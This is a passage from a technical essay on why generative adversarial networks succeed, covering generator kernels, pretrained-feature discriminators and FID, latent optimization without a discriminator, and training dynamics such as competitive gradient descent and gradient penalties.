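The same reasoning applies to the generator, because its images share weights as well. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a 2020 theorem by Domingos, which writes the output of any model trained by gradient descent as a sum of corrections from its training examples. Each correction has a weight that depends on a kernel accumulated along the whole path of training, so the kernel may change. They extend the theorem to training on random batches. For a GAN, the image that the generator makes from the random input $z$ is on average approximately

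$$G_T(z) \approx G_0(z) + \int_0^T \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[K_t(z,z')\,v_t(z')\big]\,dt$$

where $v_t(z')$ is the discriminator's push on the image from another input $z'$, and $K_t(z,z')$ is the generator's kernel at time $t$.

Suppose a generator has two inputs, and the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. If the discriminator pushes both images the same way with strength 1, each moves by 1.9 units. If it pushes them in opposite directions, towards two different kinds of real image, each moves by only 0.1. The generator therefore moves its images in the same direction 19 times as fast as it separates them. Guo and colleagues describe mode collapse this way, as a preference that starts with some inputs and spreads to the rest through the kernel, though they add that the formula does not explain how the preference starts.

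Their version for GANs takes the push $v_t$ from a fully optimised discriminator and assumes smooth densities for real and generated images. Franceschi and colleagues reject that kind of discriminator, and the densities do not exist if images lie on thin surfaces. The part about the generator's kernel still holds despite these objections, since one could replace $v_t$ with the gradient of an actual discriminator.

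### Changing the features and keeping the game

If the order in which a discriminator learns things matters, then giving it different features to start from should change the samples. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) does this by passing each real or generated image through a frozen network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Fixed random convolutions mix the network's features from four resolutions, and four small discriminators with spectral normalisation learn to separate real from generated images using the mixed features. The generator comes from FastGAN, an existing design, so the FastGAN column below shows the same generator with an ordinary discriminator.

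| Images | FastGAN | Projected GAN | StyleGAN2, trained for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 8.43 | 1.59 | 3.39 |
| Bedrooms | 8.24 | 1.52 | 2.65 |
| Faces | 12.69 | 3.39 | 3.62 |

On churches, Projected GAN overtook StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, where StyleGAN2 had taken 88 million.

The choice of feature network strongly affected the results, but networks that classified images better did not make better discriminators. The compact EfficientNet-Lite1 gave an FID of 1.65 on churches, while a vision transformer with 318 million weights gave 12.38, although it classified ImageNet more accurately than most of the others. Feature networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones. A frozen random network leaves the same architecture and number of weights to train as a frozen pretrained one, so the size of the discriminator can't explain the difference.

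One result supports the restriction account, because strong features improved FID only when random mixing handicapped the discriminator. Without the mixing, discriminators on all four sets of features gave an FID 15% worse than an ordinary discriminator, and one on the deepest features alone was five times worse. With mixing, all four together gave an FID 76% lower than the ordinary discriminator's. Sauer and colleagues explain that strong features let the discriminator win too easily, which leaves the generator with vanishing gradients, and they suspect that an unmixed discriminator uses only a few of the features.

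### FID and the features it shares

These scores can be misleading, because FID itself uses the features of an ImageNet classifier. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues generated 250,000 faces with one StyleGAN2 and chose which to count so as to minimise FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but the selected images did not look clearly better. A version of FID that uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, fell by only 4%.

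Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared a Projected GAN and a StyleGAN2 with about the same FID on faces. The Projected GAN's faces had far more distortions, and the CLIP version of FID also favoured StyleGAN2. They think that the pretrained discriminator leaks ImageNet-like details to the generator, which improves its FID. Sauer and colleagues had avoided using the Inception network in their discriminator for this reason and found that other measures ranked the models the same way, but they too reported faces with wrong proportions at record FIDs. The Projected GAN's narrow win over StyleGAN2 on faces is therefore weak evidence of better samples. Its much larger lead over FastGAN is harder to dismiss, though the true size of that lead is uncertain.

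Pretrained features remain in use. Lin and colleagues point out that the transformer GAN of Hyun and colleagues depends on a frozen feature network.

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence. They took diffusion models that generate pixels directly, continued their normal training, and added a discriminator's loss. For one model, DeCo, the FID without a discriminator was 33.27. Discriminators trained from scratch left it between 32.5 and 33.5, while most discriminators on frozen pretrained features lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0. The best of these also lowered CMMD, a distance based on CLIP features, from 0.836 to 0.736, so the gain is not limited to the classifier features that FID uses.

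The same study tested pretrained features without the adversarial game. It used a perceptual loss, which compares the features of a generated image directly with those of its target and needs no discriminator. The images became sharper, but FID rose to 34.1 and the colours became duller. Sharpening alone does not explain the discriminator's benefit, because a sharpening filter tuned to add the same amount of fine detail got FID no lower than 32.3. In this setting, then, the game and the pretrained features helped much only in combination. The discriminators trained from scratch may have had too little time to learn features as good as the pretrained ones, which came from enormous data sets. The generator was also an already trained diffusion model that kept its own loss, so the result is better evidence about refining images than about how a GAN learns to make them.

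The result also depends on what the generator can change. The same procedure gave no comparable gain on two diffusion models that produce a compressed image, which a frozen decoder then turns into pixels. Lin, Zhang and colleagues found that changes made through one such decoder carried 3.5 to 11 times less fine detail than direct changes to the pixels would.

### Convolutional generators without a discriminator

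The cleanest way to isolate the generator's contribution is to take the discriminator away. Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks*, kept the generator of DCGAN and trained it by reconstruction, a method they call Generative Latent Optimization, or GLO. Every training image $x_i$ gets its own input vector $z_i$, and training adjusts the vectors together with the generator's weights:

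$$\min_{G}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \min_{z_i}\;\ell\big(G(z_i),\,x_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. To generate new images, they fit a Gaussian to the learned vectors and draw from it.

GLO recovered several properties that people had credited to adversarial training. Moving in a straight line between the vectors of two faces produced a face that slowly turned, whereas mixing their pixels would overlay one face on the other. Subtracting the average vector of men without sunglasses from that of men with sunglasses, then adding the average vector of women without sunglasses, produced a woman with sunglasses. GLO also reconstructed celebrity faces with a mean squared error of 0.010, against 0.030 for DCGAN, though Bojanowski and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to GANs, which are not trained to reconstruct images.

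Using squared pixel error as the loss gave blurry images. A loss that compares the images at several levels of detail gave sharper ones, even though its pixel error on faces was higher (0.012). Comparing at several levels penalises a slightly shifted edge less, and so gives a better measure here, as in the example of the white line.

GLO's weak point is the quality of its new samples. Bojanowski and colleagues judged theirs by eye and called them quite good, but admitted that they trailed the best methods on images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. *Generative Latent Implicit Conditional Optimization when Learning from Small Sample* (2020) calls the low quality of images from new vectors possibly the method's main weakness. *Conditioning Generative Latent Optimization for Sparse-View CT Image Reconstruction* (2023), however, cites experiments in which GLO avoided mode collapse and clearly beat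 GANs on small data sets. Both findings fit the way GLO trains. Every training image has its own vector, so the generator can't leave any of them out. But the loss is never computed on images made from other vectors, whereas a GAN's discriminator scores images from new random vectors at every step.

So the convolutional generator explains much of what seemed to come from adversarial training, such as the smooth changes between images, but not the realism of new images. A generator's earlier training can matter more than its architecture. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) turned pretrained diffusion models into single-step generators, like those in GANs, and reached an FID of 1.16 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The paper attributes this result to abilities the models gained in pretraining.

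### Whether this is still a restriction

A defender of the restriction account can argue that discriminators are limited by the order in which they learn, and that this limit is useful because the differences they learn early are the ones that matter for realistic images. This version does not require the discriminator to be a small network, so it is compatible with BigGAN's memorisation and with the benefits of larger discriminators. It also does not depend on a Lipschitz constraint.

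But this explanation gives up most of what the word "restricted" meant. In the kernel theory, the discriminator's gradient is well defined without any of the three restrictions, even with unlimited width, no cap on its slope and unlimited training time under the least-squares loss. The feature networks with random weights are also evidence against the restriction account, since they held the discriminator back at least as much as the trained ones and gave far worse samples. Which differences a discriminator responds to seems to matter more than how much it is held back, and experiments that tighten or loosen a constraint mainly measure the latter. I would therefore count this as a rival to the restriction account. The two agree only that the ideal discriminator is the wrong model.

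The architectural explanation also has a weakness, because whatever function a discriminator learns, one can say afterwards that its architecture favoured it. A fair test would compute the kernels of several discriminators before training, use them to predict which would give better samples, and then train the GANs. The comparison of ReLU networks with and without bias terms comes close to this, but it moved the generated points directly instead of training a generator network.

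Even if discriminators learn to detect visible flaws first, as one hypothesis has it, this order helps the generator only if the generator changes before the discriminator has learned the rest. Patterns with a small $\lambda$ do shrink, though slowly, and Arjovsky and Bottou's discriminators became almost perfect within a few thousand steps against a frozen generator.

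## Whether training both networks at once explains the success

The fifth premise is that GAN training lowers the distance that a restricted discriminator defines. Training would simply minimise this distance if the discriminator always reached its best setting before each generator update. In practice, the discriminator takes only one or a few steps between updates. Schäfer and colleagues argue that this joint training explains the good samples, and that the distances behind the various GAN losses do little to explain them.

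### The GAN-dilemma

They begin with a dilemma for the divergence interpretation. Some losses, such as the original one, depend on the discriminator only through its scores, so the first premise applies and these losses cannot rank generators. Other losses also limit the discriminator's slope. These can rank generators, but a slope is a change in score per unit of distance between images, so someone has to choose how to measure that distance. The measure would have to agree with human perception, and nobody has a formula for that. Researchers have replaced Euclidean distance with several other norms, but according to Schäfer and colleagues, none has generally beaten the usual Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

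One reply is that real discriminators have limited size. Schäfer and colleagues answer that modern networks can fit even random data, citing Arjovsky and Bottou's near-perfect discriminators. Another reply is that gradient descent tends to find well-behaved functions even in networks that could express irregular ones. Schäfer and colleagues accept this for classifiers but doubt that it is enough for GANs, because a trained classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. A fully trained discriminator could therefore separate real from generated images without its output measuring how good the generated ones are.

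This last step is the weakest part of the dilemma. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's scores, so it can learn even when their values are poorly calibrated. In the kernel theory of Franceschi and colleagues, even a discriminator fully trained on a finite data set has bounded gradients, which can be useful to the generator.

### A stable point that neither player would reach alone

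Schäfer and colleagues' own answer is implicit competitive regularization. They define it as the appearance of stable points, when both networks train together, that would not be stable if either network trained against a frozen opponent. "Together" includes the usual alternating updates. Their example is a game with one number per player:

$$\min_x \max_y \; x^2 + 10xy + y^2$$

If $x$ stays fixed, the maximising player gains without limit by making $y$ larger, so gradient ascent on $y$ diverges from almost any starting point. At $x=0$ with a step size of 0.01, $y$ grows by 2% per step. At the point $(0,0)$, the maximising player therefore has the worst value of $y$ among those nearby.

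Now let both players take gradient steps at once, with step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$. Each round multiplies the pair by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-2\eta_x & -10\eta_x \\ 10\eta_y & 1+2\eta_y\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_t\\ y_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which the distance from $(0,0)$ changes per step in the long run.

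| $\eta_x$ | $\eta_y$ | Spectral radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.96 | converges to (0, 0) |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.04 | diverges slowly |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.12 | diverges fast |

The term $10xy$ makes the first row possible. When $y$ grows, it pushes $x$ the other way, and the changed $x$ then pulls $y$ back. In all three rows the eigenvalues are a complex pair, so the squared spectral radius equals the determinant:

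$$1 - 2\eta_x + 2\eta_y + 96\,\eta_x\eta_y$$

The minimising player's pull towards 0 contributes $-2\eta_x$, and the maximising player's drift away from 0 contributes $+2\eta_y$. Without the interaction, $y$ would grow on its own however small the second contribution was. The interaction averages the two effects, so the outcome depends on which player is faster. The last term is a destabilising effect of taking finite steps. The determinant is below 1 when $1/\eta_y - 1/\eta_x > 48$, so with $\eta_x=0.09$ the maximising player's step size must stay below about 0.017.

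### What slow learning stands for

In this picture $y$ is the discriminator, and a small $\eta_y$ represents a discriminator that can improve only slowly against the current generator. The idea is that as the generated images get better, their remaining differences from real images become harder to find, which has a similar effect to lowering $\eta_y$, even though nobody actually lowers it.

To connect this to image quality, Schäfer and colleagues need the hypothesis that a discriminator learns to detect a flaw faster the more visible it is to people. If that is true, generators with only subtle flaws face slow discriminators, so joint training stabilises them and stays mostly near them. The discriminator's inductive bias then acts as a measure of visual similarity, without anyone having to specify one.

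They illustrate this with two networks of 28 weights each. The generator outputs a pair of numbers whose product can't exceed $e\approx2.72$, so it can't reach the target $(2,2)$, whose product is 4. The nearest pair it can reach in ordinary distance is about $(1.65,1.65)$. When the discriminator detected errors in both numbers equally fast, the generator cycled between correcting one and correcting the other. When they scaled down the second number 100-fold before the discriminator received it, the generator kept the first number at 2 for long periods. Minimising a distance that almost ignores the second number would do roughly the same, though the generator's training didn't use that distance. The behaviour appeared in 13 of 20 runs, so it is not reliable even in this example.

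### A digit generator and a test of speed

Schäfer and colleagues trained an actual GAN on handwritten digits for 9,000 steps, until it produced good images, and saved both networks. When they then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss fell quickly to nearly zero. When they instead continued training both from the same saved networks, the loss stayed stable, and the discriminator moved away from its saved state much more slowly, as measured by its weights and by its scores on 1,000 reference images.

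They also tried the reverse, training only the generator. A few generator steps made the over-trained discriminator's loss shoot up, while the saved discriminator's loss rose slowly. BigGAN's frozen discriminator failed in the same way as the over-trained one. Schäfer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the threat of counterattack by the generator keeps the discriminator from specialising too far.

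The results fit their account, but any theory in which the discriminator is not fully trained would predict the same difference, because a discriminator can build on its progress from step to step only when the generator is fixed. Schäfer and colleagues also say that joint training from the saved state would eventually diverge, so training lingers near that state, but the state is not strictly stable.

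Their second experiment is relevant to the hypothesis about speed. They stopped CIFAR-10 training early at several stages to get generators with different Inception Scores, then trained a new discriminator against each. The discriminators started from a network that could already classify the ten CIFAR-10 categories. All eventually reached near-perfect accuracy, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher scores.

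This finding is useful because it shows that learning speed carries information about quality even where final accuracy does not. But it is far from confirming the hypothesis, which concerns particular flaws and how visible they are. Generators from different stages of training differ in every kind of flaw at once, and the Inception Score is computed by a classifier. One could test the hypothesis directly by adding flaws of known visibility to real photographs and timing how long a discriminator takes to find each one. If it immediately found a flaw that people cannot see, such as a faint regular pattern in the pixel values, that would count against the hypothesis. Schäfer and colleagues left a thorough test to later work.

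### Competitive gradient descent

If joint training stabilises good generators, an update rule that strengthens the effect should improve GANs. Schäfer and colleagues used the rule from Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*. An ordinary gradient step is the best move on a linear approximation of the loss, with a penalty on large moves. A linear approximation has no term that combines the two players' moves, so each player moves as if the other stood still. Competitive gradient descent keeps the lowest-order term that combines them and moves both players to the equilibrium of the resulting small game. For a loss $f$ that $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, the step for $x$ is

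$$\Delta x = -\eta\,\big(I+\eta^2 D_{xy}D_{yx}\big)^{-1}\big(\nabla_x f+\eta\, D_{xy}\nabla_y f\big)$$

where $D_{xy}$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which measures how each player's move changes the other's gradient, and $D_{yx}$ is its transpose.

In the game $f=\alpha xy$, for example, ordinary simultaneous steps multiply the distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\alpha^2}$ each time, while competitive gradient descent divides it by the same factor. For $\eta=0.2$ and $\alpha=6$ the factor is 1.56, and a larger $\alpha$ makes competitive gradient descent converge faster. The method also stabilises the earlier game without needing the maximising player to be slow. With both step sizes at 0.03, its spectral radius is 0.96, compared with 1.04 for ordinary steps.

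On CIFAR-10, Schäfer and colleagues combined competitive gradient descent with adaptive step sizes and compared it with Adam, the usual optimiser. They varied the loss and tried no regularisation, a penalty on weight size, spectral normalisation and the one-centred gradient penalty. The best Inception Score came from competitive gradient descent with the Wasserstein loss and no constraint on the discriminator. It was about 10% higher than the score for Adam with the same loss and a gradient penalty. The FID results were consistent with this.

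This is strong evidence against the view that training must lower a well-defined distance. Without a slope limit, the Wasserstein loss has no finite maximum, so there was no distance to minimise, yet the samples were better than those of the penalised versions. Adding the gradient penalty to competitive gradient descent did not help, although that run also took five discriminator steps per generator step instead of one.

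The evidence comes from one small generator and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$ in every run, so the baselines might have done better with more tuning. With the original GAN loss and little or no regularisation, competitive gradient descent behaved erratically, though it still beat Adam.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The inverse matrix in the formula requires an iterative solver, and every iteration needs products with second derivatives. Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, counts $4+2n$ forward passes per update, where $n$ is the number of solver iterations. An update with ten iterations therefore takes 24 passes, compared with 2 for optimistic gradient descent, an established alternative. Schäfer and colleagues found their method significantly slower than Adam with spectral normalisation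 for the same amount of computation.

Kishan replicated the 2019 results on simple games, on estimating a covariance matrix and on a GAN that learns two Gaussian clusters. On the clusters, competitive gradient descent worked at every step size tested, and the other methods diverged. Kishan also reports that the method failed on $f=3xy$ with $\eta=0.2$ when started on the line $y=\tfrac53x$. On that line the exact step for $y$ is zero and the formula still converges, so the likely cause is a solver that divides zero by zero. The replication does not cover the CIFAR-10 experiments, which are the argument's main evidence. Recent large GANs, such as the transformer models of Hyun and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, restrict their discriminators with gradient penalties.

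### Finite steps work against stability

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, tested part of the account by asking what finite step sizes do to a GAN. A gradient step follows a straight line, so it drifts off the curve that infinitely small steps would trace. To leading order, this drift is the same as changing the players' losses. If the discriminator maximises $E$, the generator minimises it, and both use step size $\eta$ simultaneously, the discriminator in effect minimises

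$$-E+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_D E\|^2-\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_G E\|^2$$

where $\nabla_D$ and $\nabla_G$ are the gradients with respect to each network's weights. The second term steers the discriminator towards flat regions of its own loss, which tends to help. The third rewards it for making the generator's gradient larger, which can destabilise training. The generator's loss changes in the same way with the roles exchanged.

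Their GANs used the CIFAR-10 networks of Miyato and colleagues, the minimax loss and plain gradient descent. Simultaneous updates did much worse than alternating ones. With a penalty that cancelled only the harmful terms, simultaneous updates matched Adam's best Inception Score on the same networks, about 7.5, but took more steps.

The toy game suggests that this does not refute implicit competitive regularization. In the determinant $1-2\eta_x+2\eta_y+96\eta_x\eta_y$, the terms $-2\eta_x+2\eta_y$ make $(0,0)$ stable and remain in the limit of infinitely small steps, while the last term is drift caused by the finite step size. With $\eta_x=0.09$ and $\eta_y=0.01$, the stabilising terms contribute −0.16 and the drift term +0.086, so drift undoes more than half of the stabilising effect. Competitive gradient descent also fits this reading. Its extra term $\eta D_{xy}\nabla_y f$ is the gradient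 of a penalty on the opponent's gradient, and it is twice as strong as needed to cancel the drift.

Two of their findings are harder to fit in. First, in a sweep over learning rates, alternating updates worked best when the discriminator's rate was more than half the generator's, while the toy game needs a much slower discriminator. Learning rates for networks of different shapes are not directly comparable, so this shows only that the toy game is no guide to setting them. Second, with the non-saturating loss, which most practitioners use, the choice between simultaneous and alternating updates made little difference. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) attributes this to the generator's gradient, because with that loss the strength of the drift depends on how confident the discriminator is.

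### Two points that circle each other

The two-point example from the first premise shows what joint training does when nothing stabilises it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin call it the Dirac-GAN, after the mathematical name for a distribution concentrated at one point. The real data are at 0, the generated point is at $\theta$, and the discriminator is the line $D(x)=-\psi x$, so $\psi$ is the strength of its push to the left. Near the solution $\theta=\psi=0$, infinitely small steps on the minimax loss follow

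$$\dot\theta=-\tfrac12\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\tfrac12\theta$$

If the generated point is to the right of the data, the discriminator's push grows until the point reaches 0. The push is strongest there, so the point overshoots, and the same thing happens from the other side. In continuous time, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes, so the pair $(\theta,\psi)$ circles the solution forever. Updating both networks simultaneously in finite steps makes the circle grow, to about 3.5 times its original width after 1,000 steps of size 0.1. Alternating the updates keeps it at roughly the same size.

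A Lipschitz constraint does not stop the circling. With the Wasserstein loss and a slope limit of 1, the best $\psi$ is 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so it jumps when $\theta$ crosses 0. Each discriminator step changes $\psi$ by only the step size times $\theta$. At $\theta=0.01$ and a step size of 0.1, moving $\psi$ from −1 to 1 takes 2,000 steps, but a Wasserstein GAN typically takes five discriminator steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge for any fixed number of discriminator steps, and they find the same for the one-centred gradient penalty.

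The zero-centred penalties R1 and R2 do stop it. With a penalty of weight $\gamma$, the second equation becomes $\dot\psi=\tfrac12\theta-\gamma\psi$, and the eigenvalues of the system are

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive $\gamma$, so the pair converges. The real part closest to 0 determines how fast it converges.

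| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | circles forever |
| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.50i$ | spirals in slowly |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | goes in without circling |
| 10 | $-0.025$ and $-9.97$ | creeps in very slowly |

A penalty that is too strong is therefore almost as bad as one that is too weak, because it flattens the discriminator until the generator gets hardly any gradient. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) finds the same three regimes (too weak, too strong and just right) in a simplified model where a gradient penalty reduces mode collapse.

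Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to general GANs. With R1 or R2, both kinds of gradient descent converge at a steady rate to a generator that reproduces the real distribution, even when real and generated images lie on thin surfaces. The theorem requires a generator that can reproduce the data exactly, small learning rates, and training that starts close to the solution. It also requires a discriminator strong enough to detect every small departure of the generator from the data, so it does not cover one that is too weak. The penalty works by damping the oscillation, which has nothing to do with estimating a distance.

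Experiments support the practical part. On ImageNet and on 1024 by 1024 face photographs, Mescheder and colleagues found that training collapsed quickly without a penalty but stayed stable with R1. But the theorem does not cover the early part of training, and some of Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues' runs with R1 alone diverged. So, for the fifth premise, theory guarantees progress towards the data only near the end of training, and only with the right penalty.

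A penalty on the generator alone can also stabilise the same two-point game. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) penalises the generator for moving away from a running average of its past weights, and proves that any positive penalty makes the game converge locally, whatever the learning rates.

More realistic models remain difficult. In *Generative Adversarial Networks*, Delgadino, Suassuna and Cabrera (2024) analyse Wasserstein GANs with weight clipping in the limit of very wide networks. They show that clipping can push the discriminator's weights to the boundary of the allowed range in finite time, after which even a very wide discriminator can no longer approximate every function. In their example, the generator eventually oscillates forever from any starting point. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) exactly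 describes training with random samples, but only for a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator.

### One discriminator step or a hundred

Changing the number of discriminator steps per generator step is the most direct way to vary how fully the discriminator is trained. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, compared 1 step with 100 on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, using DCGAN networks with spectral normalisation. They measured the minimax loss on training and held-out images. With 1 step, the two losses stayed close for all 100,000 iterations, but with 100 steps a considerable gap opened after about 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000.

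They also prove bounds on the gap, for a simplified setting in which the discriminator's problem has a single, well-curved optimum. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature in the problem. If $\kappa=100$ and the step-size constant takes a convenient value, the bound after $T$ generator steps on $n$ images grows like $T^{2/3}/n$ for joint training with equal step sizes and like $T^{51/52}/n$ for a fully optimised discriminator. With 100,000 steps and 50,000 images, these rates give about 0.04 and 1.6, ignoring constants. The second bound is uninformative because the loss in this setting always lies between 0 and 1.

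These are upper limits, so a weaker guarantee does not prove a larger error. The 100-step runs also used a discriminator learning rate five times higher, and Farnia and Ozdaglar compared the loss, not image quality. Still, the experiment varied how long the discriminator trained while keeping its size and normalisation fixed, and the gap between training and held-out images appeared only with long training. The second premise, that a finite number of images is enough, may hold for these discriminators because they train briefly.

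### Rival explanation or training-limited discriminator

Schäfer and colleagues contradict the restriction account on one point. Its fifth premise is that a good generator makes some distance small. For them, a good generator is one that training is slow to leave, and it need not be the optimum of anything. The unpenalised Wasserstein runs favour their view, because those runs had no finite distance to lower.

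On most other points, the two accounts are more similar than they look. In every experiment that supports implicit competitive regularization, the discriminator could express a much better function but hasn't had time to find it, so it is training-limited, the third kind of restriction. The new account adds that this limit lasts because the generator keeps changing, which makes what the discriminator has learned outdated. It also needs the inductive bias from the architectural explanation, because slow learning is good for images only if the discriminator learns visible flaws first.

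Whether the competition itself matters is less clear. Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Minimization Networks*, remove it by training both networks to lower a single quantity, the duality gap. This is the loss after the best discriminator has replaced the current one, minus the loss after the best generator has replaced the current one. They approximate each replacement with ten gradient steps from the current weights. For the game $cxy$, with $k$ such steps of size $\gamma$, the approximate gap works out to

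$$k\gamma c^2\,(x^2+y^2)$$

which is a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium, so nothing circles. Grnarova and colleagues report stable training, better samples and less sensitivity to settings. If that holds up at scale, good samples need no competition, though they may still need a brief look ahead, since ten steps from the current weights leave the replacement discriminator as unfinished as an ordinary one.

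In the kernel theory of Franceschi and colleagues, the discriminator restarts from zero before each generator step. One could try a similar reset in an ordinary GAN by returning the discriminator to the same pretrained weights before every generator step, training it for a fixed number of steps, and comparing the samples with those from normal joint training. The reset discriminator would get equally little training but would keep nothing it learned from earlier generator steps. If the samples were equally good, short training would be enough to produce them. If they were clearly worse, the difference would have to come from training the two networks together continuously.
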